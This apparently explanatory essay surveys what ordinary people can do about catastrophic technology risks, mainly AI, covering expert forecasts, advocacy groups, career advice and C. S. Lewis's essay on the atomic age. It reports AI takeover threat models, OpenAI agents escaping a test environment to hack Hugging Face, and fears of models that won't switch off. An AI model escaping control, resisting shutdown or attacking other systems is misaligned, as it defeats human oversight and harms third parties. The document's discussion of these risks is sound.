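# What ordinary people can do about catastrophic technology risks, and whether it is worth knowing about them

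## The two questions that alarming arguments raise

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Nuclear weapons made the idea familiar after 1945. Engineered pandemics became a concern as biologists got better at altering viruses and bacteria, and in the past few years most of the public argument has shifted to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Specialists write most of the warnings, but most of the people who hear them are non-specialists, meaning people who do not work on the technology, its safety or its regulation. A schoolteacher is a non-specialist on pandemics, and so is a physicist who designs solar cells. Neither can close a laboratory or sign a treaty, and it is not obvious what either should do after hearing a warning.

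*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times on a poll released in October 2026, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver who lives in rural Alden, Minnesota. He worried most about his job, and could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. He also thought of a film in which robots kill everybody, and said that people relate to it. He did not know where it would all end. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said.

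His remark touches on whether AI could escape human control and what he can do about it, two questions that are easy to confuse. The first depends on machines, companies and governments, while the second depends on Theusch's time, money, skills, vote and the people he knows. Some people see nothing they can do and decide that the danger must be exaggerated. Others find the danger convincing and assume that they must be able to do something useful about it. Neither conclusion follows, because a danger can be real even if a particular person can do nothing to reduce it.

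People less often ask a third question, which is whether the argument is worth knowing if it is right and they can do little about it. Learning about a danger takes evenings and may leave a person less at ease. Someone who can act on the knowledge has an obvious reason to accept this. Someone in Theusch's position would need a different reason, and there may not be one.

### The risks, and who decides about them

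Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a small number of people in each could start a nuclear war. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch. Citizens of the nuclear-armed democracies have some say over who holds that power and over budgets and treaties, but they have no say in a decision to launch.

An engineered pandemic would start, by accident or on purpose, with a pathogen that someone had altered. Many different groups make decisions that affect this risk. Scientists choose experiments, public agencies fund them and set laboratory rules, and companies that make DNA to order decide whom to sell to. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans germ weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that its members comply, and a terrorist group would ignore it.

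Loss of control of AI means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer stop them. A few companies decide how fast to build such systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump among those who disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Governments can still step in, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*,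 2026).

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI and to say who was exposed to them and who should reduce them. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the results, describes a "responsibility gap". The experts considered people who use AI or are affected by it, such as truck drivers, the most vulnerable, but put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it.

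### How far specialists disagree about AI in late 2026

Paul Christiano is about as well placed as anyone to judge the danger from AI. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made chatbots usable. He led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In such a takeover, as he describes it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would control the Earth as people do now, and anyone who tried to stop them, even the president, would have as little chance as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after.

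Christiano's figure, which news reports often shorten to "a coin flip", applies only if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. He hopes the true probability is much lower, because he does not expect the world to take the fastest path, but he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses. He said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events exists to derive a number from, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. His September figures, which Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats from Gizmodo, were 4% for a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three.

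Much of Christiano's alarm rests on recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI system speeds up the making of the next. This would happen if AI companies succeed in getting their systems to do the research that their engineers now do. In the second lecture, he said that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, as BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports.

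The most direct evidence on the mechanism came out four days before he spoke. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. But the technology writer Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic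 co-founder, accepted that this makes checking harder, and said that publishing the details could have shown other developers how to go faster.

Some forecasters moved their predictions much earlier because of the METR report. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios of AI development, now expects that an AI will outdo human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. One of its members, Eli Lifland, had previously put the middle of his range at about 2030. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported the change, agrees with its direction but thinks the chance of such a system in 2027 is somewhat below one half. He warns equally against plans that work only if the decisive events come in 2027 and plans that work only if they come later.

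Broader surveys give much later dates. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), about artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system on the market counts as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047. The definition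 explains part of the gap between these dates and Christiano's, since a system could be very dangerous and still fail to outperform a good lawyer or accountant at an acceptable price.

The same panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, which the institute defined as an event caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depend heavily on how fast AI advances. In 2030, AI is still only a capable assistant in the slow case, while in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

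| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The bottom row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which contrasts the experts' 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, which it attributes to Amodei. The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. In September the median forecast of four leading models was 6% by 2050.

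Part of the spread comes from what people count as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that in the study of 272 experts, 18 of the 24 risks were estimated to have at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a similarly low threshold, and its median expert saw a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. A non-specialist who reads "10%" in one headline and "0.3%" in another may be reading about two different events.

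Timing accounts for some of the rest. The institute finished its surveys by 10 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and before METR's report in November. Some panellists may have raised their estimates since then. But experts already disagreed well before 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average of such forecasts doesn't show that some experts are quite sure of opposite things.

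Sceptics reject the alarming forecasts for at least two reasons. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the view of intelligence behind them. In a passage quoted in the blogger Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that he doesn't need a grand theory of intelligence, because GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. The remaining disagreement is about how much a very intelligent system could do before slow physical experiments held it back.

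In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such probabilities are vague intuitions made to look quantitative, since no validated model or method produces them. Christiano says nearly the same about his own figures, but he wants governments and companies to react immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic state needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts people's freedom, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't meet that standard.

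### What the public thinks, and three useful terms

Most non-specialists watching this dispute have formed a view. In the poll behind the report that quoted Theusch, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The poll surveyed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, using a panel that NORC at the University of Chicago recruits by random sampling. Its margin of error is plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) puts the "too fast" share at 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

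These answers show which side people take but not the issue's *salience*, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Two people may both say "too fast", but one may change her vote over it while the other never thinks of it again. The poll did not rank AI against the cost of living or health care, so its 64% could reflect a powerful movement or a passing opinion.

*Efficacy* is the belief that an action works and that one can take it. A woman may believe that strict regulation would make AI safe and still have low efficacy, because she sees no way for someone like her to bring it about. A voter who wants slower AI development but trusts neither party to deliver it is in a similar position.

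The *marginal effect* of an action is the difference one more person makes by taking it, given what others do. If 10,000 people have already written to a senator, the marginal effect of the next letter is whatever changes because the senator receives 10,001 letters instead. Efficacy is a person's belief about their influence, so it can be higher or lower than their actual marginal effect. Theusch's remark shows that his efficacy is low, but no poll can settle whether he is right about his influence.

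### Four answers

People who have heard the warnings and asked what to do tend to settle on one of four answers. Some think they should join in by speaking up, lobbying, giving money or changing jobs, because the outcome depends on whether enough people act. Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures to a podcast audience, begged concerned listeners "to get off the sidelines" while there was still time. Others think they should live normally, take the precautions a sensible person would take anyway, and focus on the work and people in front of them. A third group wants to understand the matter as well as they can, even if they never get a chance to act, because they think a true picture of the world is worth having. A fourth group prefers to look away, leave the danger to the people whose job is to deal with it, and keep their attention for things they can change.

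Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can still choose differently among these four because they disagree about other facts: how much one person's actions can change, how people react to alarming conclusions (some with dread, some with denial), whether knowing about the risks harms the person who knows, and whether a non-specialist can judge the arguments.

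## The case for joining in by speaking up, lobbying, giving money or changing jobs

Rob Wiblin wrote *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) for people who, like Ron Theusch, feel that AI is out of their hands. Wiblin presents podcasts for 80,000 Hours, a British charity that helps people use their careers to reduce the risks from AI. He would like more of his audience to work on the problem full time, but he accepts that most can't and argues that they can still do a good deal. Others who are just as alarmed agree that non-specialists should act, but some think his advice is wrong for most people.

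### Why public concern might change policy

Wiblin thinks most of the persuading has been done. He writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast and want companies to develop it more carefully, but don't rank it among the issues that matter most to them. He expects policy would change if they did and their governments knew it, because politicians fear public opinion and, above all, blame for a disaster that voters had warned them about.

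Wiblin also argues that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything) if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it. They need machines worth tens of billions of dollars, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. China might carry on alone, so he lists ways to get it to stop too: technical briefings, concessions in other areas, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage by US hackers.

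Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, says in 80,000 Hours' *Julian Gewirtz on the AI risks that actually scare Beijing* that China's own sense of the danger at home is most likely to change Beijing's approach. He thinks the next most likely influence is seeing the United States regulate its own companies, a "costly signal" that Washington takes the risks seriously. If Gewirtz is right, an American who presses Congress for rules at home is also helping a little with China.

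The AP-NORC poll only partly supports Wiblin's picture of American opinion, because someone who fears for their job can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without thinking about extinction. Wiblin's claim that the issue can quickly become more important to voters also has some support. Democrats won heavily in the November 2026 midterm elections, and he judges that AI was "maybe the fourth or fifth biggest driver" of the backlash. That is a campaigner's rough guess, and it doesn't separate fear of extinction from anger about jobs or electricity bills.

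Politicians can change their language quickly, though that is not the same as changing their votes. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned in public that AI could kill everyone. Within about 48 hours, Fortune (2026) reported, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Fortune connects this with the "Overton window", the policy analyst Joseph Overton's idea from the 1990s that politicians can safely hold only a limited range of positions on an issue, and that the range shifts as people repeat ideas that once sounded extreme. But Coxon's warning made news because he had worked at a leading AI company. A schoolteacher who says the same thing at dinner shifts the range much less, if at all.

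Wiblin admits elsewhere that the hardest step in his argument is getting from public concern to law. The president could veto a strict law, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override the veto. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his plan for the new Congress, tough rules don't yet have that much support. He expects that slowing the race will probably take another incident at least as shocking as the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When it comes, lawmakers will turn to whatever proposals already exist. So part of his case for writing letters now is that they make the issue familiar and attach a few specific proposals to it before Congress is ready to act.

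Congress could also take some steps before an incident. Wiblin mentions measures that both parties already like, such as requiring AI companies to secure their models against theft and protecting their whistleblowers. He would also like more money for the federal agency most likely to regulate AI, which has a budget of about $15 million a year. These are better requests for a first letter than a worldwide ban, because a member of Congress could grant them.

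None of this shows how much difference one more person would make. Wiblin says that each person has a modest effect and that the public together could have an enormous one, probably larger than that of the AI companies. Both claims could be true even if a single letter had no noticeable effect.

### What Wiblin asks people to do

Wiblin offers seven projects and tells his readers to pick one and start that week. The first four are all ways of speaking up.

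He begins with friends, family and colleagues, because many worried people never mention their worry. People judge which opinions are sensible by listening to those they trust, so he thinks a calm remark from a respected colleague can do more than a stranger's article. He suggests noticing which acquaintances are starting to worry and sending them something good to read or watch, telling people how one's own thinking changed, and writing to a group chat whose members trust one's judgment. Somebody in that chat may later take a full-time job in the field. Speaking up is useful outside the United States and China too, since he thinks a middle-sized country could set off a reaction elsewhere by declaring a national emergency over AI companies automating their own research.

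Wiblin also suggests posting the same views on social media. He says that someone is paying for networks of fake accounts that oppose all regulation, that he sees them every day, and that journalists and officials who scan these sites may mistake them for public opinion. He thinks there are too few specialists to correct this, so ordinary users have to do it by repeating what they really think. He doesn't know who runs the accounts or say how many there are. His suggestion would make sense even without them, since people who post about politics are rarely typical of the public.

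He describes contacting elected representatives in more detail than any other project. He cites surveys in which more than 90% of congressional staff said a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff may be wrong about what sways members, or may have answered out of politeness, but his reasoning doesn't depend entirely on the figure. On most issues an office hears from almost nobody, so staff may take one personal letter as a sign that other people are worried and didn't write.

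He says a good letter gives the writer's address to show that they are a constituent, explains what they think and how the matter affects them, makes one specific request and asks for a reply. Identical form letters count for much less, and an AI-written message is weak evidence that anyone cares. As such messages become more common, a phone call or a visit will stand out more. He recommends following up every six months or so, and says that anyone who hasn't yet spent a day on this still has useful things to do.

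Wiblin also suggests facts to mention in the letter. One is that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. But METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. An aide who knows this may trust the rest of the letter less.

The fourth project, for people who want an argument, is replying to viral posts that contain false claims about AI. Wiblin thinks most of these claims are honest mistakes, and that some come from people's need to protect themselves psychologically from accepting the threat.

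### What the campaign groups ask for

Three groups that want governments to restrain AI also ask the public to act, but in rather different ways.

PauseAI, a network of volunteers who want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, goes furthest in asking people to act together in public. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference, describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Attendees asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements about the risk of extinction, and support for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act. Local organisers described recruiting at festivals and repeatedly going back to the same representatives. The participant had expected something wilder from what people said about PauseAI online, but found its strategy reasonable.

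PauseAI also suggests tasks for people with particular jobs. A 2025 version of its *Take action* asks lawyers to draft policy and answer government consultations. It asks people who work in AI to avoid research that would speed up progress towards superintelligence, and to raise the risks with their managers. It asks newcomers to alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, to consider campaigning instead unless they are extremely skilled or have had an important new idea. PauseAI believes that without a pause there isn't enough time for their research.

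*Talking to friends and the public*, a guide from the London campaign group ControlAI, advises volunteers to start from whatever the other person already cares about. With someone who worries about climate change, a volunteer might point out that people built powerful technologies before they understood the effects, and then draw the parallel with AI. The guide recommends quoting the people who build the systems, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said that the bad case is "lights out for all of us". It warns against using jargon and against dismissing a person's other concerns about AI. ControlAI wants to regulate only a "sliver" of AI, the unusually dangerous part, and it tells volunteers to make clear that useful AI can go on thriving.

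The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, wants an "off-switch", meaning the international agreements and physical equipment that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects. MIRI's *Take Action*, parts of which date from 2024, mainly asks readers to start conversations about extinction and to keep learning. MIRI prefers methods that reach many people, so a podcast with a few hundred listeners may be worth more than a private talk. It warns readers not to assume that somebody else is handling the problem, and just as firmly not to do something useless because they feel they must act. MIRI thinks governments are unlikely to act well unless people raise awareness, but it doesn't claim that raising awareness is enough.

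A PauseAI volunteer might spend a Saturday at a march, a ControlAI volunteer might spend it talking to a sceptical brother-in-law, and a MIRI supporter might try to get on a local radio show. The groups also differ over how soon to mention extinction. ControlAI's suggested conversation works up to it through present-day problems, while MIRI puts candour first, and Wiblin tells letter-writers who fear extinction to say so directly. ControlAI's approach is easier on the listener, but the listener may go away worried about facial recognition without ever hearing that the volunteer fears extinction.

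### The view that only a few people matter

*How can average people contribute to AI safety* was prompted by a passage from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. He describes most people as "acutely aware of AI but powerless", and writes that only staff at AI companies and some people in government and the military have any influence over where AI goes. If he is right, a worried person should try to join, fund or lobby those few, and general awareness is worth little.

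Nikola Jurkovic makes the sharpest recent version of this case in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), posted on 13 November on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He relies on METR's report on Anthropic and a comparison with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. According to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the speed-up that METR measured in October 2026 doesn't arrive in that scenario until around March 2027. Jurkovic concludes that, without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence could come in early 2028, the middle of his range. He argues that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to make its systems safe, avoiding catastrophe would then require pausing or drastically slowing AI development within 6 to 12 months of his post.

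Jurkovic believes that most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans that can't work before that deadline. He thinks non-technical people have two promising options now. They can press the AI companies to slow down without waiting for any government, or they can lobby California's state government for a law or an executive order. He would add lobbying Congress or the White House only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face happened in the next six months.

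Jurkovic and Wiblin both expect Congress to need a shock before it slows AI. Wiblin wants people to write to Congress now so that it is ready, while Jurkovic wants them to try to influence someone else until the shock comes.

80,000 Hours gives reasons to think that pressing companies can work. Its summary of another Wiblin episode describes a good record for internal objections by staff, investigations by journalists and public campaigns, considering how little effort people have put into them. Companies compete hard for talented staff, many of whom want to do the right thing, so they need to avoid looking like villains. In the same summary, 80,000 Hours also gives reasons for doubt. It accuses Anthropic of promoting a federal bill that would make it harder to stop dangerous training runs, and OpenAI of firing three safety researchers on evidence that was weak at best. Employees' influence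 may not last either, because they have it only while the companies need them, and the companies are trying to automate their work.

Luisa Rodriguez, Wiblin's colleague, used to answer "yeah, maybe" when friends asked whether they should leave their jobs for AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027* (2026) she tells them to do it now, including those whose work saves children's lives. She thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, after which companies might have models that outthink people, don't do what people want and won't switch off. She wants listeners who could do the work to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

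On priorities, Rodriguez cites Claire Zabel, who runs a programme at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving for projects that would help if time is short. Zabel thinks most people should influence AI companies from inside or outside, work on policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that pays off quickly. She also calculates that if someone has a year to make a difference and needs three months to learn the field and find a role, waiting one month uses up about 11% of the nine months left for useful work. Rodriguez tells her audience that Coefficient Giving is one of her employer's biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends.

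In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, complains that talk about doing good tends to dwell on fair-trade shopping and turning off the lights, when a job takes up far more of a person's effort than either. His organisation is named after the hours in a career, 2,000 a year for 40 years. This reason for concentrating on careers doesn't depend on any date. The argument is strong for someone choosing a career but weaker for a 58-year-old truck driver, who has fewer of those hours left and may have few openings in the field. It also doesn't show that his spare hours are worthless.

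Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, also discusses jobs, but his advice is much less urgent. On his blog, Cold Takes, several years before METR's report, he advised people to form their own views of the risks or to work for an organisation whose leaders they trust. He thought it better to build skills outside AI-related work while waiting for a great fit than to rush into a mediocre one. He disliked the attitude that this is the most important time ever and therefore time to be a hero, which he thought could do harm. He thought people should work at a pace they can keep up.

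These positions depend on beliefs about how much time is left and whose decisions count.

| View | Who decides | Time left | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | Elected governments, once enough voters care | Short, with incidents likely to speed up opinion | Talk, post, write and visit |
| Jurkovic | AI companies and California; Washington only after a far worse incident | 6 to 12 months to secure a pause | Press companies, lobby the state |
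| Rodriguez | AI companies, fast-moving lawmakers, and the people who test and press them | Perhaps 12 to 18 months | Change jobs now |
| Karnofsky | People in key jobs who are good at them | Enough to build skills first | Wait for the right role |

Which steps make sense depends heavily on how soon AI advances. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. On those odds, someone who gives up a good career for a one-year emergency has probably mistimed it, and slow work such as building a membership or training for a government post has years to pay off. On Jurkovic's odds, slow work is nearly useless. Someone who can't choose between the two forecasts has some reason to favour steps that help in both cases, such as telling friends and writing letters, which take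 little effort.

Nobody will have time to write to a president who is about to order a nuclear launch, so letters can only influence slower decisions such as budgets and treaties. There is more time to influence rules for laboratories and DNA companies. If Wiblin is right that congressional offices hear from almost nobody on most issues, a letter about screening DNA orders may stand out more than another letter about AI.

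### How broad the movement should be

On a Saturday in March 2026, protesters met outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand an end to the AI race. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One protester carried a sign hoping that the companies' chips would shatter. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a packed crowd around a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", which was closer to the wider public's worries than the real signs were. The article argues that campaigners for AI safety may never succeed unless they attract many more kinds of people.

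Transformer also describes how this small group and many people outside it reacted differently after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house on 10 April. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation, as did most people in the AI world, but many people on Reddit and Instagram cheered. Many people outside the safety movement are angry at AI companies, and the movement doesn't speak for most of them.

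Climate campaigners have shown one way to reach such people. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with uniting varied groups behind a common goal, partly by tying long-term danger to harms people could already see, such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, tells Transformer that the climate and AI safety movements both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". She thinks the climate movement's main lesson is to use different tactics at once, with some groups changing how the public thinks and others pushing for particular measures.

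Applied to AI, this would mean marching with people who have lost work to AI or who object to a data centre near their homes. That brings in far more people, but it can make the demand less clear. A legislator who faces a mixed crowd can retrain some workers and move one data centre while the race to superintelligence continues. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan explains that he joined a later march in San Francisco because it had a single demand, and that he wouldn't have joined one against AI in general. The organisers wanted the head of every major AI company to publicly commit to pausing the development of more powerful models if every other major company credibly does the same.

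The dispute is easier to settle if one separates a broad membership from a broad list of demands. MIRI would rather have a large coalition than a small, passionate one. It fears that a partisan quarrel would do great damage, because any lasting policy will need support from both parties and from other countries. But it makes only one demand, the off-switch. Rodriguez names people as different as Bill Gates, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and the pope who want tighter limits on AI. They agree only vaguely, though, and might not stay together once someone wrote down the limits. A narrow demand with wide appeal, like the one that attracted Sloan, avoids much of this difficulty. It would not satisfy someone whose main grievance is a lost job, and campaigners who need that person's vote will have to offer something else in return.

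### Steps for different amounts of time and money

A person with one hour can talk to someone who trusts them or write one personal letter. If Jurkovic is right, Californians should write to their state government before Congress. Other Americans can ask their members of Congress for one of the modest measures that both parties like. People in other countries may achieve more in an hour than they would in Washington, because fewer people compete for their representatives' attention. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a maths teacher who helped to set up PauseAI Australia reports that contacting politicians directly "actually works". The teacher admits that 50 people close to politicians would do it much better, but sees no sign that 50 such people are doing it. One volunteer's impression can't show how well it works, but the teacher is right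 to consider whether anyone better placed is trying.

A day a month is enough time to join a group. A local PauseAI group offers company and practice in lobbying, and a legislator's office is more likely to remember someone who visits twice a year than someone who writes once. The time would also cover a basic education in the subject. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luke Muehlhauser on the most important AI safety work nobody is doing*, a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening is a sufficient foundation for people entering the field, which takes about seven weeks at half an hour a day. A volunteer who has done this will make fewer mistakes when talking to legislators.

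A $100 gift to research on AI risk adds very little when the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, is struggling to find people to fund. Muehlhauser, who leads its grants for AI governance, says that many of the organisations he would like to see could attract substantial backing if somebody built them. His colleague Max Nadeau offers new groups between $200,000 and $2 million before they have any results. Coefficient Giving also recently gave $160 million to a single new research centre.

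Groups that organise the public, however, are very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, according to Vael Gates in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026), who says that money would help within weeks rather than months. Gates founded one such group, and the organisations wrote most of their own descriptions in the post without independent checks, so the post may oversell them. Still, the shortage looks real in at least one case, as a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* asked how PauseAI would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October. Small donors who accept the case for mass pressure can therefore do most where large funders don't give.

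People with money but little time to study the options can let somebody else choose. A *Donation guide* (2025) for AI safety suggests that people giving up to $1,000, with less than an hour to spare, use a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose staff compare projects for donors. One donor who chose independently first gave to PauseAI on a guess that protests work, then reviewed the research and became fairly confident that peaceful ones do (*Where I am donating in 2025*, 2025).

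Changing careers is the most demanding option, but more people can do it than think they can. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* was written by an editor who had worked mostly on religion and medieval history. Besides researchers, organisations in the field need people who can explain things to the public, run events, hire staff and deal with government. Young academics take a bigger risk, because leaving their subject for a while can ruin their chances of returning. Jobs in US national security usually require citizenship and often a security clearance, and 80,000 Hours warns that entry is slow, so they hardly suit anyone who shares Rodriguez's view of how much time is left.

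Some people who enter the field to help will make things worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, warns that people who go to work in AI to reduce the danger end up, by default, making the systems more powerful. A job in testing or policy carries less of that risk than a research post at a company racing its rivals. Rodriguez also acknowledges that applicants may hear nothing back, and that 80,000 Hours' advisers find people drop out reasonably often once they see how much work a switch takes. But she is asking for applications before Christmas, and people can apply without resigning, then follow Karnofsky's advice by turning down a job that doesn't fit.

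## The case for living normally and taking sensible precautions

Most people who hear a plea to change jobs before Christmas will go to work as usual, and they may be right to. Three years after the bombing of Hiroshima, C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer, defended living normally, and people worried about AI still share his essay. One admirer who reposted it for them especially recommends the first three paragraphs, but the rest of the essay is stranger and changes what the opening means.

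### Lewis on the atomic bomb

In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) tells his readers not to exaggerate how new their situation is. Plague came to London almost every year in the sixteenth century, and Viking raiders might once have landed on any night. His readers already lived with cancer, air raids and car accidents. Even before the bomb was invented, all of them were certain to die, many unpleasantly, and scientists had only added one more possible cause. The first thing to do, he says, is to pull ourselves together. He writes that bombs may break our bodies but "they need not dominate our minds", and that if one comes, people should be teaching, praying, bathing the children or playing darts.

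This part of the argument is about a person's own death, and its strength depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, is 58, and ordinary causes kill a little over 1% of American men of that age each year. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. On that estimate, AI adds very little to Theusch's existing risk of death. But Paul Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. Even if only some of those cases end in mass death, AI could be about as likely to kill Theusch in that time as everything else combined.

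Lewis expects readers to object that the bomb could end civilisation as well as individual lives. He asks what they had expected civilisation to come to before the bomb. Scientists predict that the Earth will become uninhabitable and the universe will run down, so if nature is all there is, the human story ends in nothing. He compares nature to a sinking ship whose passengers hear that the boiler might blow up now. He grants that they would care, but he thinks those who knew the ship was sinking would be less frantic than those who imagined it might arrive somewhere.

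Lewis then turns to religion. He thinks someone who believes that only nature exists can commit suicide, have as good a time as possible, or defy the universe by living according to human values. He much prefers defiance, but argues that it fails too, because in a purely natural universe those values would be accidents. Human reasoning would also be an accident, which would undermine the science that led people to believe that only nature exists. He infers that people are spirits who come from outside nature. In his view, they should follow a moral law even when it looks suicidal, and should never put survival first, not even the survival of the species. He thinks nothing is more likely to destroy a nation than a determination to survive at all costs.

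A commenter on the reposted essay accepts its point about individual deaths but doubts its point about civilisation, because it matters whether we die out thousands or millions of times sooner than necessary. The commenter is right, because people have good reason to protect civilisation even if it will end eventually. Readers who don't share Lewis's religion can still take his advice to stay calm, but that advice gives them no reason to think extinction unimportant.

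Lewis never claims that nuclear war is unlikely, or that governments should ignore the bomb. He calls pulling ourselves together the *first* action, which leaves room for others. For some readers, the sensible work he wants people to be doing when the bomb comes might be arms control. His ending also limits what frightened people may do. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone would still, on Lewis's view, have no right to throw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house.

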